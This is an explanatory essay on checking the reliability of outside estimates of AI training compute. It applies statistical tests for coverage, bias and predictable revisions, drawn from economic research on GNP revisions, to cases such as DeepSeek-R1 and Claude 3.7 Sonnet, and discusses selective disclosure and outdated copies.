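Counting hits also treats a miss by 11× the same as a miss by 1,000×. A more sensitive test divides each error, in orders of magnitude, by the standard deviation for its grade (0.30, 0.61 or 0.91) and squares the result. If the grades are well calibrated, the squares should average about 1, and with 20 independent cases the average will be between 0.54 and 1.57 nine times in ten.

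### Bias

An analyst can pass the coverage test even if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If all the Likely figures are three times too high, every true value is still inside its range.

Averaging log₁₀(new value / old value) across revisions shows whether they tend to go in one direction. The average should be near zero if they don't. On a logarithmic scale, a halving and a doubling cancel (−0.30 and +0.30), as they should. The plain average of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like a 25% increase.

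How close the average revision should be to zero depends on the grade and the number of cases. Nine times in ten, the average should be within a certain distance of zero: the grade's half-width, in orders of magnitude, divided by the square root of the number of cases. For 20 Likely figures, that is 1 ÷ √20, or 0.22, a factor of about 1.7 either way. For 20 Speculative figures, it is a factor of about 2.2.

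This assumes independent errors. If the 20 figures come from the same source or method and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor of 1.7 grows to 5.3, and the 20 cases give about as much information as two independent ones. It therefore makes sense to test each method separately and to apply any correction only to unchecked figures made the same way. A small set can also show little about bias. In Epoch AI's trial of benchmark imputation, five of the seven listed results were too high, but an unbiased method would produce at least five high results 23% of the time.

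### News or noise

If a reader can predict whether an analyst's next revision will go up or down, the analyst has left some available evidence unused. Mankiw and Shapiro framed this as a choice between two descriptions of an early estimate.

In the first case, the early figure is the true value plus a measurement error, called noise. Later revisions remove some of the error. The early figure therefore helps predict the revision, because an unusually high figure probably contains an upward error and will probably come down.

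A revision is called news when the early figure was the best forecast anyone could have made with the information available at the time. The figure changes only because new information arrives, so nobody could have predicted the revision beforehand.

In an invented example, an analyst calculates a model's training compute from a leak, with a Likely-grade error, and gets ten times the trend for models released that year. Similar models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of only 0.4 orders of magnitude. Weighting the leak and the trend by their precision gives a best estimate of only about twice the trend. If the analyst publishes the raw figure, readers can expect the next revision to cut it by a factor of about five on average.

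If each analyst had already allowed for what similar models used, the tendency of top-ranked estimates to be too high would largely go away.

Mankiw and Shapiro tested 28 quarters of GNP growth, from 1976 to 1982. The revisions were large. When the estimate published 15 days after a quarter ended showed no real growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2% a year. Yet they were mostly unpredictable, and neither the early figures nor interest rates, stock prices or the season helped to forecast them. The spread of real growth rates also rose with revision, from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones. Revisions that add news widen the spread, because a cautious forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, whereas revisions that remove noise should narrow it.

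Large revisions aren't necessarily a sign of poor work. The only revision that proved predictable, between the estimates 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was also the smallest.

Later research has been less favourable to first estimates. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that estimated GNP growth changed by an average of 1.6 percentage points between the 15-day and final estimates, against average growth of 2.9%, and that early estimates sometimes get the direction of growth wrong. Studies of other series, including industrial production and the index of leading indicators, found noise, as had earlier work on the US money supply. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the Federal Reserve, which both measures and controls the money supply, may have been more reluctant than the GNP statisticians to adjust its raw data by judgement.

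An analyst of training compute faces the same choice between publishing a formula's result as is and adjusting it first. Three checks on the changelog would show which the analyst did. The simplest is to split the estimates into those above and below the trend for their release date. If nine of ten above-trend estimates were later revised down, the likely cause is noise in the original estimates, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if revisions were equally likely to go up or down.

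The spread around the trend is another clue, though it takes many models to measure. A third clue is whether successive revisions of the same figure go in the same direction. Mankiw and Shapiro cite William Nordhaus's finding that forecasters in many fields, including those predicting nuclear power capacity, tend to correct their errors only gradually. If the second revision repeats the direction of the first in 15 of 20 cases, there is only a 2% chance of seeing at least that many repeats by coincidence.

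Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 may follow this pattern. In addition to 6.4×10^25 and 2.1×10^26 FLOP, its 2026 data lists 3.8×10^26, graded Likely. If the three figures appeared in that order, both revisions were upward, by a combined factor of about six. But one model isn't enough to show a habit, and without dates and reasons for the revisions, a reader can't rule out a change of definition.

The test can mislead, as Mankiw and Shapiro also explain. Errors in neighbouring estimates can be related even when the analyst wasn't slow to learn, if the truth about the first wasn't available when the analyst made the second. An analyst who overestimates three Claude models before Anthropic discloses anything has repeated one error without a chance to correct it, but overestimating a fourth in the same way after a disclosure would be a failure to learn.

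### Estimates that developers later answered

These tests would work best on a long list of outside estimates, each with the grade it held and the figure the developer later published, but few such cases are known.

| Model | Outside estimate | Grade at the time | Developer's later figure | Estimate ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training only | $1 million | None | $294,000 | 3.4 |
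| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10^26 FLOP | None | "A few tens of millions of dollars", or about 2×10^25 FLOP | About 5 (1.7 to 14) |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3×10^26 FLOP | None | Under 10^26 for "most" 2026 models | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | Speculative | None | Unknown |

The R1 estimate comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek had described its reinforcement learning but not its cost, so the article multiplies about 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question, 4,000 tokens per answer, 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter. It uses 8 instead of the usual 6 because this model's attention takes unusually many operations when it generates text. The result is 6.1×10^23 FLOP for the main phase, or about $1 million. The article gives the same $1 million for all of R1's post-training and describes that figure as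 about equally likely to be too high or too low.

DeepSeek then published its chip time in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours in the main phase and 80 hours in the next, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the chips ran as fast as they had in pre-training, the main phase took about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, so the estimate of 6.1×10^23 was nearly five times too high.

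The author had named the number of questions per step as the biggest source of uncertainty, because DeepSeek had reported it only for earlier work. The author said this uncertainty could make the estimate too high by a factor of two. Halving the main-phase estimate still leaves it more than twice the later figure, so something else was wrong. An error of 3.4× would be just outside the range for a Confident figure and well inside the range for a Likely one.

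The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case is less precise. Ethan Mollick's article had apparently counted it among models of about 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's correction, which Willison reproduced, gave a cost but no operation count. The table's figure of 2×10^25 was converted from that cost and has its own wide range.

Neither scored estimate had a grade, and two cases are far too few for any of the three tests. Both estimates were too high, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Anthropic's December 2026 statement doesn't change the score because it doesn't name the models and Epoch AI's 2026 data have no compute figures for the Claude models released that year.

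*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated Epoch's estimate of the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question, and that Google's figure for Gemini was similar. These figures are for running a model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that anyone can estimate training compute well.

Analysts can build a longer list without waiting for developers. They can take well-documented models, hide the published totals, and estimate them from the kind of evidence available for models whose totals are secret, as Epoch AI did with test scores. The people making the estimates must not already know the totals. Analysts can also publish ranges now that a later disclosure could contradict. Epoch AI has done this for several OpenAI models, giving 80% ranges of 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o mini and 10^24 to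 10^26 FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo. If OpenAI ever disclosed the totals, about four in five such ranges should contain them.

### Which figures get disclosed

Even a long list could mislead, because developers choose what to disclose. Suppose outsiders overestimate the compute of 50 models and underestimate that of 50 others, so they have no bias. Developers who want to look efficient, or to stay below a legal threshold, correct 40% of the overestimates and 10% of the underestimates. The list then has 20 estimates that were too high and five that were too low. Chance would produce at least 20 overestimates out of 25 about 0.2% of the time, so the bias test would strongly indicate a bias that doesn't exist. Both scored cases in the table fit this pattern, since in each the developer's figure made its training appear to use less compute.

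Mandatory disclosures, such as the spending MiniMax and Z.ai reported for their stock-market listings, are better evidence. But they are useful only for checking an estimate of a company's total, not an estimate for a single model.

Some models are also harder to estimate than others. An analyst might do well on open models from DeepSeek and Meta and badly on GPT-4. The open models are the ones with published compute figures, so good coverage on them is weak evidence of good coverage on models whose compute is secret.

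Counting bounds would also distort the list, because a bound can show that an estimate missed but not that it hit. If a developer says that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, an estimate of 3×10^27 graded Likely is a miss. An estimate of 5×10^25 could still be a hit or a miss, because the true total might be 10^24.

### When the later figure is wrong

A small error in the developer's figure hardly matters. If the figure is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the range for judging a Likely estimate widens from 10× to about 10.1×, and the range for a Confident one widens from 3.2× to about 3.3×.

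A mismatch in scope matters much more. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gives $294,000 as the cost of training R1. But R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training cost about $5.3 million at the same price per chip-hour. Comparing the $294,000 with Epoch AI's total of about $6.3 million would make Epoch AI's estimate look more than 20 times too high. With pre-training included in both, the totals are $6.3 million and $5.6 million, a gap of 13%.

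The same estimate was therefore 3.4 times too high for post-training and nearly right for the whole model. The reader should score whichever quantity the grade covered and record in the changelog what the disclosure covered.

When a developer discloses a model's training compute, the earlier estimate has to be judged by the grade it held before the disclosure. By Epoch AI's published rules, GPT-4's compute figure should be Speculative because it depends on a leak, but Epoch AI's 2026 data grade it Likely, at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI disclosed a total of 3×10^26, the estimate would be off by a factor of 14, which is a miss for a Likely estimate but a hit for a Speculative one. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't show which grade came first.

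### Silence and old copies

The delay between new evidence and a revision is a better sign of an analyst's diligence than the number of revisions. Thirty revisions in a year may reflect careless first estimates or diligent follow-up, and none may mean that every estimate was right or that the analyst never rechecked them. If DeepSeek publishes its chip-hours and one analyst updates the R1 estimate within a week while another takes a year, the second analyst's other figures are probably out of date too. Recording "checked on this date, no change" would also distinguish estimates that have survived review from those that nobody has reviewed.

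Epoch AI lists R1 at 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which is 2×10^23 more than DeepSeek-V3. That difference is close to what the disclosed chip-hours imply. Epoch AI lists the May 2025 update of R1 at 4.0×10^24 FLOP, which is 7×10^23 more than DeepSeek-V3 and closer to the old estimate of the difference. DeepSeek may have used more compute for the update, or Epoch AI may have corrected the R1 entry but not the entry for the update.

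Old values last even longer in copies. DataHub hosts a copy of Epoch AI's data from 19 March 2026 and describes its links for scripts and AI agents as "permanent and safe to hardcode". A program that relies on those links will keep using the March figures until someone refreshes the copy, even if Epoch AI has since changed them. Written reports have the same problem. Erben and colleagues put R1's post-training at roughly 20% of its compute, closer to the 16% that Epoch AI's early estimate implies than to the 5% that DeepSeek's chip-hours imply.

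When five datasets list the same outdated number, they contain one estimate and four copies, so a reader should score it once, under the name and date of whoever published it first.
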